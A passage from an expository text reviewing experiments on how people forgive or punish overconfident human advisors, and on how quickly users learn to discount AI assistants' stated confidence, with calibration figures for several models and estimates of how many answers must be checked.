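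Status is broader than belief in a particular claim, so a group might still respect a colleague while quietly checking her figures. That explains only part of the conflict, because the mock witnesses who made a confident error also lost credibility on matters unrelated to the error.

### A written boast and a confident posture

Tenney, Meikle and colleagues (2019), in *Is Overconfidence a Social Liability?*, offered a way to reconcile the findings. The team included Anderson and Moore, two of the three researchers behind the status studies. The team noticed that the mock witnesses had said how sure they were, whereas people in groups rarely do so and mostly show confidence through their behaviour.

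In the first experiment, 444 people recruited online practiced identifying the emotions in ten photographs of faces. They then chose a partner for a second round, in which the pair's average score would determine their chances of winning $50. The two candidates had supposedly done the same practice round, and some participants read what each had written about his performance. The confident candidate claimed to have done better than the vast majority, and the cautious one thought he had probably scored below average.

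Other participants watched 30-second videos in which the candidates talked about things like their home towns and siblings. The confident one sat with his arms spread over the chairs beside him, looked up at the interviewer and spoke firmly. The cautious one hunched forward, looked down and spoke softly. Participants chose a partner, learned that both candidates had scored below average, and chose again.

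Tenney and colleagues repeated the experiment with three variations. In one, the task was to guess people's ages instead of their emotions, in case judging faces had made participants unusually attentive to body language. In another, the candidates were women. In the third, students met the candidates for a minute each instead of watching videos, and learned that both had scored about average. The table shows how many participants chose the confident candidate.

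| Version | Written claim, before results | Written claim, after results | Manner only, before results | Manner only, after results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment (444 people) | 68% | 40% | 69% | 67% |
| Guessing ages (201 people) | 59% | 36% | 69% | 66% |
| Women as candidates (311 people) | 69% | 38% | 71% | 66% |
| Meeting in person (256 people) | 60% | 37% | 66% | 65% |

At first, a confident manner swayed participants about as much as a written claim did, and those who had seen only the manner hardly changed their choices when they learned the scores.

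The ratings behind these choices show that the confident candidate on video lost some favor with participants. In the first experiment, participants used a scale from 1 to 6 to rate how much they wanted to work with each candidate and how much they trusted him to do well.

| Candidate | Written claim, before | Written claim, after | Video, before | Video, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 4.39 | 2.80 | 4.12 | 2.82 |
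| Cautious | 3.19 | 3.19 | 3.07 | 2.45 |

The confident candidate ended up with almost the same rating whether he had boasted in writing or only acted confident. The cautious candidate kept his rating if he had written that he probably did badly, but lost more than half a point if he had only looked unsure. The experiment with women shows the same pattern. Part of the apparent penalty for boasting is therefore credit for an admission that proved correct, which a timid manner doesn't earn. Participants who met the candidates in person, however, lowered the confident one's rating more after a written boast (0.89 points) than after a confident conversation (0.41).

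These experiments also varied both how candidates expressed confidence and what they were talking about. Candidates in the written version made a claim about the test, while candidates on video talked about something else. The results could mean that people forgive confidence expressed without words, or that they forgive confidence that isn't about anything in particular.

### Plausible deniability

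Tenney and colleagues favour the second interpretation. They argue that a confident manner usually gives advisors plausible deniability, because after an error they can claim they never promised to be right. Listeners can't tell from a loud voice whether the speaker is 60% or 95% sure, or whether the confidence concerns the task at hand. It is also harder to describe a voice to a third person than to repeat a speaker's words. And because people can't see themselves as others do, advisors can credibly say they never meant to look so sure.

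The earlier example of the calibrated advisor and the bluffer shows how much this ambiguity could protect a bluffer. Suppose a listener thinks a firm voice is equally likely to mean 95% or 60% confidence. The listener should then expect a calibrated advisor who uses that voice to be wrong 22.5% of the time, halfway between 5% and 40%, and the bluffer to be wrong 40% of the time. An error multiplies the odds that the advisor is a bluffer by only about 1.8. If the listener started with even odds, the probability that the advisor is a bluffer rises to 64%, compared with 89% after an error at a stated 95%.

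To test whether people accept such denials, Tenney and colleagues repeated the first experiment with 462 people. This time, after the poor scores came out, both candidates said they had expected them and claimed never to have been confident. Participants rated the credibility of this reaction and the candidate's trustworthiness, again from 1 to 6. The confident candidate averaged 3.63 if he had only acted confident and 2.33 if he had written that he did well. The cautious candidate averaged 4.98 if he had put his doubts in writing and 4.05 if he had shown them on video.

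Participants unsurprisingly disbelieved a denial that contradicted a statement they had just read. The experiment shows that a denial is more plausible when the partner conveyed confidence through manner rather than in words, but it does not show that deniability is why people keep choosing the confident partner.

### Tying the manner to a task

The rival explanation is that people find a confident manner attractive in itself, so they forgive confidence even when they know it was unjustified. If so, what the confidence was about should not matter. Tenney and colleagues tested this by showing all participants the same silent behaviour and changing only what they believed they were watching.

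In the videos, a confident man nodded and moved his finger fluidly as he answered questions on a tablet, while a cautious man hesitated and moved his head from side to side. The researchers told some participants that the men were doing the emotion-guessing practice round, and told others that the men were rating products online. Everyone then learned that both men had done badly in the practice round. The analysis covered 536 people, after the researchers excluded 34 who misidentified the more confident man and one with a duplicate IP address.

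Among participants who thought they had watched the practice round, the share choosing the confident man fell from 83% to 47%. Among those who thought he had been rating products, it fell from 77% to 63%. The videos were identical, so his manner cannot explain the difference. His confident manner lost its advantage when viewers knew which task he was confident about and saw that he had done it badly.

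However, 53% then chose the cautious man, which was not a statistically significant majority, so the confident man lost his lead but did not clearly fall behind. Tenney and colleagues suspect that this is partly because his initial lead was unusually large.

In a fifth experiment, 302 university participants played managers and watched five-second clips of two advisors, both employees, recommending business decisions such as adding a product line. One advisor sounded sure of both his recommendations, and the other was sure of one and hesitant about the other. Some participants heard the clips, some heard them and also read how confident each advisor said he was, and some watched in silence. They then learned that each advisor had been right about one decision and badly wrong about the other.

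| What participants saw | Chose the confident advisor as better at the job, before results | After results | Believed the confident advisor about a new decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Video with sound and stated confidence | 71% | 42% | 32% |
| Video with sound | 83% | 45% | 38% |
| Silent video | 73% | 56% | 57% |

After learning the results, none of the three groups had a statistically significant preference about who was better at the job. On a new decision, though, the cautious advisor was clearly more credible to participants who had heard the advisors speak. Hearing a firm voice say "We will add Product line A" had much the same effect as also reading that the advisor was confident. Confidence can therefore count against an advisor without being put into words, as long as it is clear which claim it belongs to.

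Participants who watched without sound still thought the confident advisor had been surer of his decisions than the cautious one (4.91 compared with 3.31 on a scale from 0 to 6). This counts against the objection that they had seen him as a confident person in general and so had nothing to hold against him. But they thought him less sure of those decisions than participants who heard him did. When Tenney and colleagues adjusted for these impressions, the silent group no longer differed significantly from the group that heard and read the claims. Its difference from the group that only heard them shrank but remained. Tenney and colleagues regard weaker impressions of task confidence as part of deniability. A sceptic could say instead that participants were responding to how much overconfidence they perceived, which would make a separate idea of deniability unnecessary.

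### What attractiveness still explains

Plausible deniability explains why people do not punish a confident manner, but not why they still prefer it. Once participants know that two candidates scored equally badly, excusing the confident one should make him only as appealing as the other. Yet 63% of those who thought they had watched him rate products chose him, as did about two thirds of participants in the experiments with videos or meetings.

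Some of this preference may be reasonable. Tenney and colleagues note that an assertive voice can be a sign of general ability, and ten practice questions are weak evidence against that impression. Participants may also have preferred some partners just because they liked them, and the partner experiments gave them little reason to resist this. The pair's scores were averaged and nobody had to rely on the partner's confidence in any answer, so a poorly calibrated partner was no worse for a participant's score than a calibrated one with the same ability.

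Confidence matters more in an advisor than in a companion or teammate, because people use an advisor's confidence to decide what to do. Among participants who watched the advisors in silence, the confident one's lead disappeared, and the two were rated almost equally after the results (3.50 and 3.53). Being attractive may help confident people more when others are choosing a companion or teammate than when they are deciding whose judgment to trust, but the two kinds of experiment differed in too many ways to be sure.

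The evidence fits the status studies reasonably well. Kennedy and colleagues manipulated confidence through voice and posture, and in ordinary groups nobody can say exactly what a dominant member promised. But this explanation is after the fact, because those three studies did not compare confidence about a specific claim with general confidence.

### Deniability in words

Speakers can also avoid commitment through their choice of words. Mazzarella, Reinecke and colleagues (2018), in *Saying, presupposing and implicating*, compared people who state something false with people who only hint at it. In one story, the reader supervises a design team and asks why the projector is missing from the conference room. Adam replies that Louis removed it and that it is at the central office. Joe replies only that Louis gave a presentation at the central office yesterday. The projector later turns out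 to have been misplaced, and Louis had used a different one.

Readers then chose which colleague to ask for advice about kindergartens, and 73% of the 41 people in this comparison chose the one who had hinted. In a repeat with 50 people, 70% did. They were not significantly more inclined to punish the one who had made the false statement with a demeaning project. The analysis included only readers who agreed that the hint had been intended, so they were not excusing the speaker on the grounds that he had been misunderstood. But readers may have trusted Joe because his sentence was literally true.

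Hinting gives a speaker some protection from blame, but the message often doesn't get across. Of the 210 people in the first experiment who read a hint, 130 either did not think the speaker had meant it or weren't sure.

Presenting a claim as background did not protect speakers in the same way. For example, "It was Louis who removed the projector" assumes that somebody removed it. When that assumption proved false, readers trusted the speaker about as much as one who had stated it outright. A further experiment with 151 people also found no difference.

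A single word can change how much room a firm prediction leaves for excuses. Kenneth Adelman, a former American official, predicted that a war would be a "cakewalk". Nathan Meikle, one of the researchers who ran the partner and advisor experiments, argues in an article by Medical Xpress (2018) that predictions usually leave some deniability, but "cakewalk" leaves almost none because even one death is enough to dispute it.

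An overconfident advisor is generally penalized only for a claim specific enough for the outcome to prove it wrong. Stated probabilities meet this condition only partly. "I am 95% sure" is exact about the advisor's confidence, but an advisor who says it and is wrong can reply that this was the one case in twenty. Only a long record can refute such an advisor, which helps explain why Price and Stone's students did not punish the financial advisor with the extreme forecasts. Even a long record may not be enough, because Tenney and colleagues point out that an advisor can also create deniability by attacking the test results or the people who report them.

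### Chatbot text as claim and as manner

A chatbot has no posture or tone of voice, but its text, like human speech, mixes claims with style. This comparison is an inference, because all the experiments on deniability used human speakers.

Detail most resembles a stated claim. If a chatbot gives a drug dose as 100 milligrams or names the year of a treaty, the user can check the answer and find it wrong. A confidence label or percentage is also a claim, about how likely the answer is to be right. Fluency is closer to manner. Smooth wording and an orderly layout may make an answer seem well informed, but they add no claim that a user could later point to as false.

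An unhedged tone falls between the two. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), which varied the tone of AI models' written reasoning, treats expressions such as "definitely" and "without doubt" as marks of high certainty, and cites earlier work in which a confident tone increased trust even in wrong answers. If a chatbot says "definitely" about a particular fact, people can hold it to that as easily as they can hold a witness to a confident statement. A plain sentence without "probably" or "I think" also commits the speaker to the fact, but does not show how sure the speaker was. A general notice that the chatbot can make mistakes would then work as a standing denial. Judging by the evidence on human denials, the notice should protect a chatbot that only sounds fluent better than one that explicitly says it is certain.

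The closest test of a claim stated by a chatbot only partly supports this reasoning. In interviews, Warren and colleagues asked chatbot users to imagine a confidence rating that proved misleading. Users found low confidence in a correct answer confusing but acceptable, and considered high confidence in a wrong answer a serious failure. One said he would be "very mad" and would probably not use AI again. Another said that if a wrong answer was marked as low confidence, he had at least understood the warning.

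In their experiment, however, the effects of the confidence ratings and source information disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. Those effects were already small, so the answer's correctness may have outweighed the chatbot's claims about it.

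## How quickly users learn that an AI assistant is overconfident

A person who sees only one answer from a chatbot has no track record to judge it by. Regular users see hundreds of answers, and the wrong ones give them a chance to learn how much to trust the assistant's confidence. They should learn fastest when they soon find out whether each answer was right. Programmers who run every piece of code an assistant writes get nearly this much feedback, and researchers can provide it in an experiment by telling participants the result.

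### Fifty answers with immediate feedback

Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, gave 200 people this kind of feedback. On each of 50 trials, participants watched coloured dots move for one second and saw which colour an AI had picked as the most common, along with its stated confidence. They judged whether the AI was right, immediately learned whether their judgment was correct, and earned a cent if it was. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could do well only by learning what the AI's confidence meant.

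The AI was right half the time, so always trusting it was no better than guessing. Each participant saw one of four patterns of confidence. The last two columns show how often participants judged the AI correctly.

| Pattern | Typical confidence when right | Typical confidence when wrong | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 73% | 27% | 62% | 86% |
| Overconfident | 88% | 50% | 55% | 87% |
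| Underconfident | 50% | 12% | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 27% | 73% | 42% | 69% |

People accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers in the first ten trials but only 19% in the last ten. By then they also accepted 92% of its right answers, so they had learned to tell the two apart rather than just to distrust all its answers.

Li and Steyvers explain this learning with a model in which two terms turn the AI's stated confidence *c* into the user's own estimate *v* of the chance that the answer is right:

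ln(*v* / (1 − *v*)) = *b* + *w* × ln(*c* / (1 − *c*))

Both sides use log odds, which are 0 at a probability of 50% and about 2.2 at 90%. Baseline trust, *b*, is the user's tendency to believe the AI regardless of its stated confidence. Confidence sensitivity, *w*, is how much the user's estimate shifts when the stated confidence changes. A user with *b* = 0 and *w* = 1 accepts every stated probability as given. After each answer, the user compares the outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong) with their estimate and adjusts *b* and *w* in proportion to the difference, which psychologists call the prediction error.

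Participants began by trusting the AI a little too much, treating an answer marked 50% as about 65% likely to be right. In the overconfident group, baseline trust then fell from 0.62 to −1.9, while confidence sensitivity rose from roughly 0.55 to 2.8. Put into the formula, these values mean that participants at first saw an answer marked 60% as 70% likely to be right, but by the end saw it as only 32% likely. For an answer marked 90%, the perceived likelihood rose from 86% to more than 98%. Participants had learned to rely on answers marked 90% and to distrust those marked 60%, nearly all of which were wrong.

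In the model, with this group's average learning rates, an early wrong answer given at 90% confidence lowers the user's estimated chance that the next such answer is correct from 86% to 77%, while a correct answer raises it to 90%. The wrong answer has more effect mainly because it is more surprising.

The reversed pattern, in which higher confidence meant lower accuracy, was much harder to learn. Over the last 20 trials, 44% of participants in that group still judged the AI correctly no more than 60% of the time, compared with fewer than 15% in the other groups. The confidence sensitivity of these 44% had dropped to about zero, so they were ignoring the AI's stated confidence, whereas those who learned the pattern ended at −2.15. People seem able to learn that confidence is too high or too low, but many cannot learn that it is reversed.

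The experiment made learning easy. The overconfident AI stated nearly 70% confidence on average but was right half the time. An ideal judge using its stated confidence to tell right answers from wrong ones would have been correct 97% of the time. Participants could not form their own opinions, and because the session took about nine minutes, Li and Steyvers could not test whether the learning lasts. They expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or missing. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted to the quality of an advisor's help only when they got explicit feedback.

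### After a few confident errors

Li and Steyvers' AI exaggerated its confidence in the same way throughout. Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues had earlier studied an AI that was reliable, then briefly very wrong, then reliable again, in *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty* (2023). Participants saw 60 invented quiz questions with the AI's answer and confidence, judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgment, and then learned the result.

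In the comparison group, the AI was right about 70% of the time, and its confidence was 45% to 85% when it was right and 20% to 55% when it was wrong. Another group saw the same pattern except on questions 11 to 15, where the AI was wrong every time with 70% to 100% confidence. The comparison group bet 7 cents on average and judged 89% of the answers correctly, while the group that saw the confident errors bet 5 cents and judged 78% correctly. In an analysis of each person's bets before and after the errors, the drop was 1.4 cents.

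Dhuliawala and colleagues then varied the number of confident errors.

| Confident errors | Fall in bets | Average bet up to question 40 | Average bet after question 40 | Winnings from question 19 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6.6 cents | 6.8 cents | 207 cents |
| 1 | 0.5 cents (not significant) | 6.2 cents | 6.4 cents | 188 cents |
| 3 | 0.8 cents | 5.9 cents | 5.9 cents | 193 cents |
| 5 | 1.4 cents | 5.4 cents | 5.3 cents | 158 cents |
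| 7 | 1.2 cents | 5.5 cents | 5.5 cents | 147 cents |
| 9 | 0.9 cents | 5.6 cents | 5.8 cents | 118 cents |

A single confident error made no significant difference. Five errors lowered bets for the rest of the session, although the AI's confidence was reliable on all 45 remaining questions. Participants' judgment recovered more than their bets did. After nine errors, they correctly judged 72% of answers up to question 40 and 84% after it, compared with 92% in the group that saw none. The drop in bets did not grow steadily with the number of errors, so the exact sizes of the drops are uncertain.

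Much of the lasting caution was reasonable. By the end of the session, a user who had seen five confident errors would also have seen about 14 right answers with confidence of 70% or more, so such answers had been right only about three times in four. The user also could not know that the bad spell was over. The bets are an imperfect measure of trust in the AI, because people were betting on their own judgment of each answer, and a low bet could mean that they no longer knew how to interpret the AI's confidence.

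An AI that was right with very low confidence on five questions damaged trust less than one that made overconfident errors. Participants won 5.2 cents per question in the comparison group, 4.2 after the underconfident answers and 4.0 after the overconfident errors. In another experiment with maths and trivia questions, the AI made confident errors on only one of the two subjects. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that subject and by 0.53 cents on the other, so users partly extended their distrust to the subject on which the AI had made no confident errors.

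Feedback can increase reliance on an AI. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024), 1,511 people predicted whether couples who had met at speed-dating events would want a second date, then revised each prediction after seeing an AI's. People who learned the outcomes gave the AI's advice more weight overall. But those who followed the AI and then found that their own first estimate had been better relied on it much less for later couples, and often moved their predictions away from its advice.

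### How well current assistants' confidence matches their accuracy

How much users of real assistants have to learn depends on the model. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, asked leading models 41 questions about an invented set of financial documents, three times each, and requested a confidence figure with every answer. When the folder held only the relevant documents, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of at least 90% on all 123 answers, averaging 98.5%, but only 83% of the answers were right. Anthropic's Fable 5 gave a confidence that high on 97 answers and was almost perfectly calibrated on them, with an average confidence of 94.5% and an accuracy of 94.8%. When the folder also held many irrelevant documents, Fable 5's average confidence on answers above the same threshold was 93.5%, and its accuracy was 88.9%.

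These figures probably overstate the gap for GPT-5.6 Sol. Sánchez later found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, such as dates written in a different format. After a provisional correction, the share of wrong answers given with at least 80% confidence, across all models, fell from 72% to about half. High-confidence errors remained common under every scoring he tried.

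Other 2026 tests also find large differences between models. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the Brier score to grade the confidence that 15 models stated in their answers to 200 multiple-choice questions. The best two, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105). Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident. Five models did worse than 0.1875, the score a guesser would get by answering at random and always claiming 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367.

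Overconfidence depends on the difficulty of the task as well as on the model. In Michael, BenShushan and colleagues' *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), 11 models from 2025 or earlier averaged 88% confidence and 79% accuracy. They were overconfident on hard tasks, such as logic puzzles from law school entrance tests, but underconfident on easy ones, such as science trivia. People show the same pattern, known as the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues also had models guess a person's age at death and estimate the chance that the guess was within a given number of years. For a one-year margin, the models' average confidence was 34%, but the real chance was under 10%.

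An assistant can also show doubt by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, measures what it calls a hallucination rate in its test of factual knowledge, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. The rate is the share of questions a model answers wrongly, out of all those it answers wrongly, answers in part or declines. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%. On an earlier version of the test, OpenAI's rate fell from 92% with GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% with GPT-6 Astra (Artificial Analysis, 2026). If a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, a rate of 92% means about 37 wrong answers, 51% means about 20, and 4% means fewer than two.

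Most of these researchers asked the models to state their confidence as a number, but users seldom do this and have to judge confidence from the wording. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue that models are still poor at matching their wording to their uncertainty, so a model that gives sensible figures when asked may still sound equally sure of everything in ordinary conversation.

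The usual training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant may contribute to its overconfidence. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six open-weight models and found that this training improved accuracy but worsened calibration. The models were also more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own than when the same answer appeared as the user's. The average difference was 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the researchers asked.

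### How many answers a user has to check

Suppose an assistant always implies that it is 95% certain but is right only 80% of the time. As with the calibrated advisor and the bluffer, each checked answer shifts the odds between the two figures. A right answer multiplies the odds in favour of 80% by 0.80/0.95, or 0.84, and a wrong one by 0.20/0.05, or 4. If the assistant really is right 80% of the time, the average change in the logarithm of the odds per checked answer is

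0.8 × ln(0.80/0.95) + 0.2 × ln(0.20/0.05) = −0.137 + 0.277 = 0.140

If an assistant claims 95% confidence but is right 80% of the time, each answer a user checks adds an average of 0.140 to the log of the evidence against that claim. Evidence of 20 to 1 requires a total of ln 20, or about 3.0, so the user needs to check about 21 answers. If the assistant is right 90% of the time, each check adds only 0.0207 on average, and the user needs about 145. At 93%, each check adds 0.0038, and the user needs about 800.

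Users check only some answers, so they have to receive many more than that. The table uses the two checking rates from the photograph experiment, 0.63 of every five answers checked for a confident advisor and 1.58 for an unconfident one. The last two rows use Sánchez's rounded figures for GPT-5.6 Sol and for Fable 5 with the irrelevant documents included.

| Implied confidence | Accuracy | Checked answers needed | Answers received, at 0.63 checks in five | Answers received, at 1.58 checks in five |
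|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 21 | 170 | 68 |
| 95% | 90% | 145 | 1,150 | 460 |
| 95% | 93% | 800 | 6,300 | 2,500 |
| 98% (GPT-5.6 Sol) | 82% | 12 | 95 | 38 |
| 93.5% (Fable 5) | 88.9% | 206 | 1,600 | 650 |

The confident advisor's rate is more relevant to an assistant that always sounds sure. At that rate, someone who asks 20 questions a day would need a little over a week to learn that an assistant is overconfident if it is right 80% of the time. If it is right 93% of the time, they would need more than ten months, and the developer may well have replaced the model by then.

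These are averages, and luck matters a lot. After 21 checks of the 80% assistant, only about four users in ten would have evidence of at least 20 to 1. The calculation also overstates how quickly users learn, because it assumes that they start with even odds, remember every result and already have the correct alternative figure in mind.

Overconfidence is harder for a user to detect when errors are rarer. The 80% assistant would make about four errors in 21 answers, when its confidence implies only one. The 93% assistant would make about 56 errors in 800 answers, when its confidence implies 40, and few people would notice the difference without a written record.

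In Nizri, Azaria and colleagues' *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025), groups of 30 people saw 20 rain forecasts each, followed by the actual weather, and rated how much they trusted the system. Ratings did not appear to differ between a calibrated system and one whose stated probabilities were off by about nine points on average. An assistant that claims 89% and is right 80% of the time would take almost 90 checks to expose, so participants could not have learned much from 20 outcomes, which may help to explain the result.

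A small gap between confidence and accuracy also does less harm. A user who believes an assistant at 95% when it is right 93% of the time will make only about two more mistakes per hundred answers than expected. But because of the hard-easy effect, a small average gap can hide a large one on hard questions. Suppose the assistant is always 95% confident but is right on 95% of easy questions and 75% of hard ones, and one question in ten is hard. Its overall accuracy is 93%, and a user who checks answers at random needs about 800 checks to detect the overconfidence. A user who can tell which questions are hard and checks only those needs about 13, because all the overconfidence is there.

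### Discounting the confidence and keeping the assistant

In most of the experiments on human advisors, listeners either believed overconfident advisors or stopped trusting them. Users of an AI assistant can also discount its stated confidence and keep using it. Li and Steyvers' participants did this when they learned to distrust answers marked 60% and rely on those marked 90%. If they had rejected the AI altogether, they would have lost its correct answers too.

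How much users gain by discounting an assistant's stated confidence depends on how well the assistant can tell which of its answers are more likely to be right. It may do this fairly well even when it is badly overconfident. Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra choose 100 unsolved conjectures from geometric analysis, and told it to include only those it had at least an even chance of settling. The model gave a probability for each and then tried to prove or disprove them. After the researchers removed 13 that were already solved or badly stated, the average forecast for the remaining 87 was 62%. The model solved nine, or 10%.

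The forecasts were still useful as a ranking. A solved problem had a higher forecast than an unsolved one 71% of the time. The model solved four of the 17 problems with a forecast of 75% or more, and five of the other 70. A mathematician with time for only 17 problems would have got four solutions by choosing those with the highest forecasts, compared with fewer than two on average by choosing at random. If they had taken the forecasts literally, they would have expected at least 12. The benefit of the ranking is uncertain because it rests on nine successes, several of which shared a method of proof. Overconfidence this large is at least easy to discover, since about five attempts are enough on average to give odds of 20 to 1 that the success rate is 10% rather than 62%.

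A discount learned in one setting may be wrong in another. Because of the hard-easy effect, a user who learns from easy questions that an assistant is too modest could then trust it too much on hard ones. The wording of the request for a confidence figure also matters. Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. Both models' confidence was close to their accuracy of just over 90% and separated right answers from wrong ones very well, with discrimination scores of about 0.94 and 0.96. But when the researchers reworded the request for confidence in the same answers, the figure crossed the 80% mark for 4% to 9% of them. A user who trusts everything above 80% would have treated those answers differently because of the phrasing.

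Trivia questions may also overstate how well models' confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues report that this discrimination usually falls between 0.70 and 0.85 on realistic factual questions. They simulated a well-calibrated model with discrimination of 0.71 that was wrong 25% of the time. To bring its errors down to 5% by dropping the least confident answers, a user would have to discard 52% of the right ones.

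Discounting an assistant's confidence helps least when the assistant, like the base-rate advisor, is equally confident about everything. When the folder in Sánchez's test included irrelevant documents, Fable 5 was right on 89% of the answers it marked 90% or more, 65% of those it marked 80% to 89%, and only one of the six it marked below 60%. A user could learn these differences. On the same task, GPT-5.6 Sol marked 118 of its 123 answers 90% or more. Its user could learn to read "98%" as roughly 80%, but would still have little idea which answers to check.

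## What users do when they cannot check an AI assistant's answers

A user needs to check about 21 answers to discover that an assistant is overconfident if it claims 95% confidence and is right 80% of the time. A programmer who runs every piece of code could do that in a day, but someone who asks an assistant whether to leave a job may never find out whether the advice was good. How long an assistant's overconfidence goes unnoticed therefore depends partly on what people use it for.

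### Which answers users can check

Jones and colleagues, in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, write that feedback on advice can come late, as with financial, dietary or career advice. It can also depend on many things besides the advice, as with job applications and business decisions. It may never come for unsettled historical, interpersonal and political questions. The table applies these distinctions to common uses of assistants.

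| Use | What shows whether the answer was right | How soon | What can mislead the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | The program runs or fails | Seconds | It may run and still be wrong in cases nobody has tried |
| Settled facts, such as a date or a drug dose | A reference source | Minutes | The source may be wrong or hard to interpret |
| Health advice | The patient recovers or doesn't | Days to years | Many illnesses clear up anyway |
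| Legal and financial advice | A ruling, a tax bill, a return on savings | Months to years | Courts, markets and other people also affect the result |
| Personal decisions | Usually nothing decisive | Perhaps never | The user never sees how the other choice would have gone |
| Disputed history and politics | Usually nothing decisive | Perhaps never | Informed people disagree |

A health outcome is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, even when it comes quickly. Suppose that 80% of people with some complaint recover within a week on bad advice, and 90% on good advice. A patient who recovers should raise the odds that the advice was good by only an eighth (0.9/0.8), and one who doesn't should halve them. If the advice is in fact bad, each illness adds an average of 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.9) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.1), or about 0.044, to the log of the odds that it is bad. Starting from even odds,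 it would take about 67 illnesses to reach odds of 20 to 1.

People use AI assistants heavily for questions whose answers they cannot easily check. They can judge a draft letter by reading it, but not most advice. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes a study of 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations. According to a summary by the United Nations University, *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*, about 29% of messages sought practical guidance, meaning personalised advice, ideas and help with everyday tasks. Requests for information had grown from 14% to 24% of messages, and writing had fallen from 36% to 24%. These three uses still led in the second quarter of 2026, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*.

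More than 5% of ChatGPT messages concern health care, according to OpenAI figures reported in Medical Economics' *40 million people now use ChatGPT daily for health questions* (2026). Chengpeng Mou, an OpenAI executive quoted in Willison (2026), says that seven in ten health messages in American data are sent outside clinic hours. Many of these users could not have asked their doctor then.

Coding gives the quickest feedback, but most ordinary users don't use chatbots for it. In a 2025 survey of 1,000 American users by Warren and colleagues, 9% had used a chatbot for coding in the previous 30 days, and 50% for research or recommendations. Professional use is probably easier to check than these figures suggest, since OpenAI says its published usage data exclude company accounts and its coding tool, Codex.

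Tech.co's *73% of ChatGPT Uses Are Non-Work Related, OpenAI Study Finds* gives 1.9% as the share of conversations about relationships, feelings and personal reflection. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants said they asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week. These estimates can both be right because the first counts conversations and the second counts people. Someone who sends a hundred messages a week, three of them about a dilemma, would be among the 45% even though only 3% of their messages ask for personal advice. Personal decisions also include matters such as jobs and purchases, which the 1.9% leaves out.

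### How often users check

Of the 1,000 people in Warren and colleagues' survey, 14 said they always checked a chatbot's answers, 39 said they never did, and the rest said they checked some. They mostly searched online or read the sources the chatbot gave. Asking the chatbot how confident it was ranked among the least common methods. In *Verification Without Distrust* (2026), 68% of participants said they always verified factual content, 52% numbers and 48% work-related output. The two surveys are compatible, because a person can check every date and no advice, but both rely on what people say they do.

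People most want to know when a chatbot is not confident about subjects where its answers are hardest to check. In the Warren survey, 79% thought this was important for health, 77% for legal matters and 72% for financial planning, compared with 59% for everyday information such as recipes.

Records of behavior show a sharper split between users. For *The Decision to Verify*, Mert Yazan and colleagues had 199 people answer six multiple-choice questions with a chatbot that was right on three of them. A browser extension recorded the pages they opened, and a button led straight to a web search. Eighty-two people visited a page other than an AI tool on every question, and 63 did so on none. Whether the chatbot was right had no significant effect on whether people looked elsewhere. They were more likely to look if they thought the question was hard for a chatbot, but differences between individuals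 mattered far more.

Only 1% of the non-AI pages users visited were ones the chatbot had linked to. A link can make an answer look well supported even if nobody opens it. One person Warren and colleagues interviewed said links made it seem as if the chatbot had done its research, although some had led that person to fake or missing websites.

Looking things up did not reliably help either. Participants who opened more ordinary web pages were no more accurate, but those who consulted other AI tools were. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or nearly fit the question, such as which South American country has the second-highest plant biodiversity after Brazil. The chatbot answered either Colombia, which was correct, or Venezuela, which was not. Searching on such a question turns up more claims, and the searcher still has to decide which to believe.

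Without a source, people can hardly tell a wrong answer from a right one. In Warren and colleagues' experiment, some people saw a chatbot correctly give the usual starting dose of the blood pressure drug labetalol as 100 milligrams twice a day, while others saw it give 500. Across this and two other topics, participants rated right answers 3.78 out of 5 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.63.

Omissions are harder still to notice, because there is no false statement to look up. Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025), in *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, asked people to plan events such as a camping trip and offered them plans written by an AI model, each with one key step deleted. In the first study, 200 people chose whether to see the AI's plan. Those who took the advice wrote more detailed plans, but they failed to check it thoroughly and missed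 key information, even though a notice on the screen had reminded them that AI systems make mistakes and the most complete plan for each event won $10.

The second study, with 300 people, assigned the advice at random. Seeing it made people more confident both in the AI and in their own planning, although nobody told them whether the plan was good. Users may therefore come to trust an assistant more just by using it for tasks with no clear right answer.

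### An assistant that was always wrong

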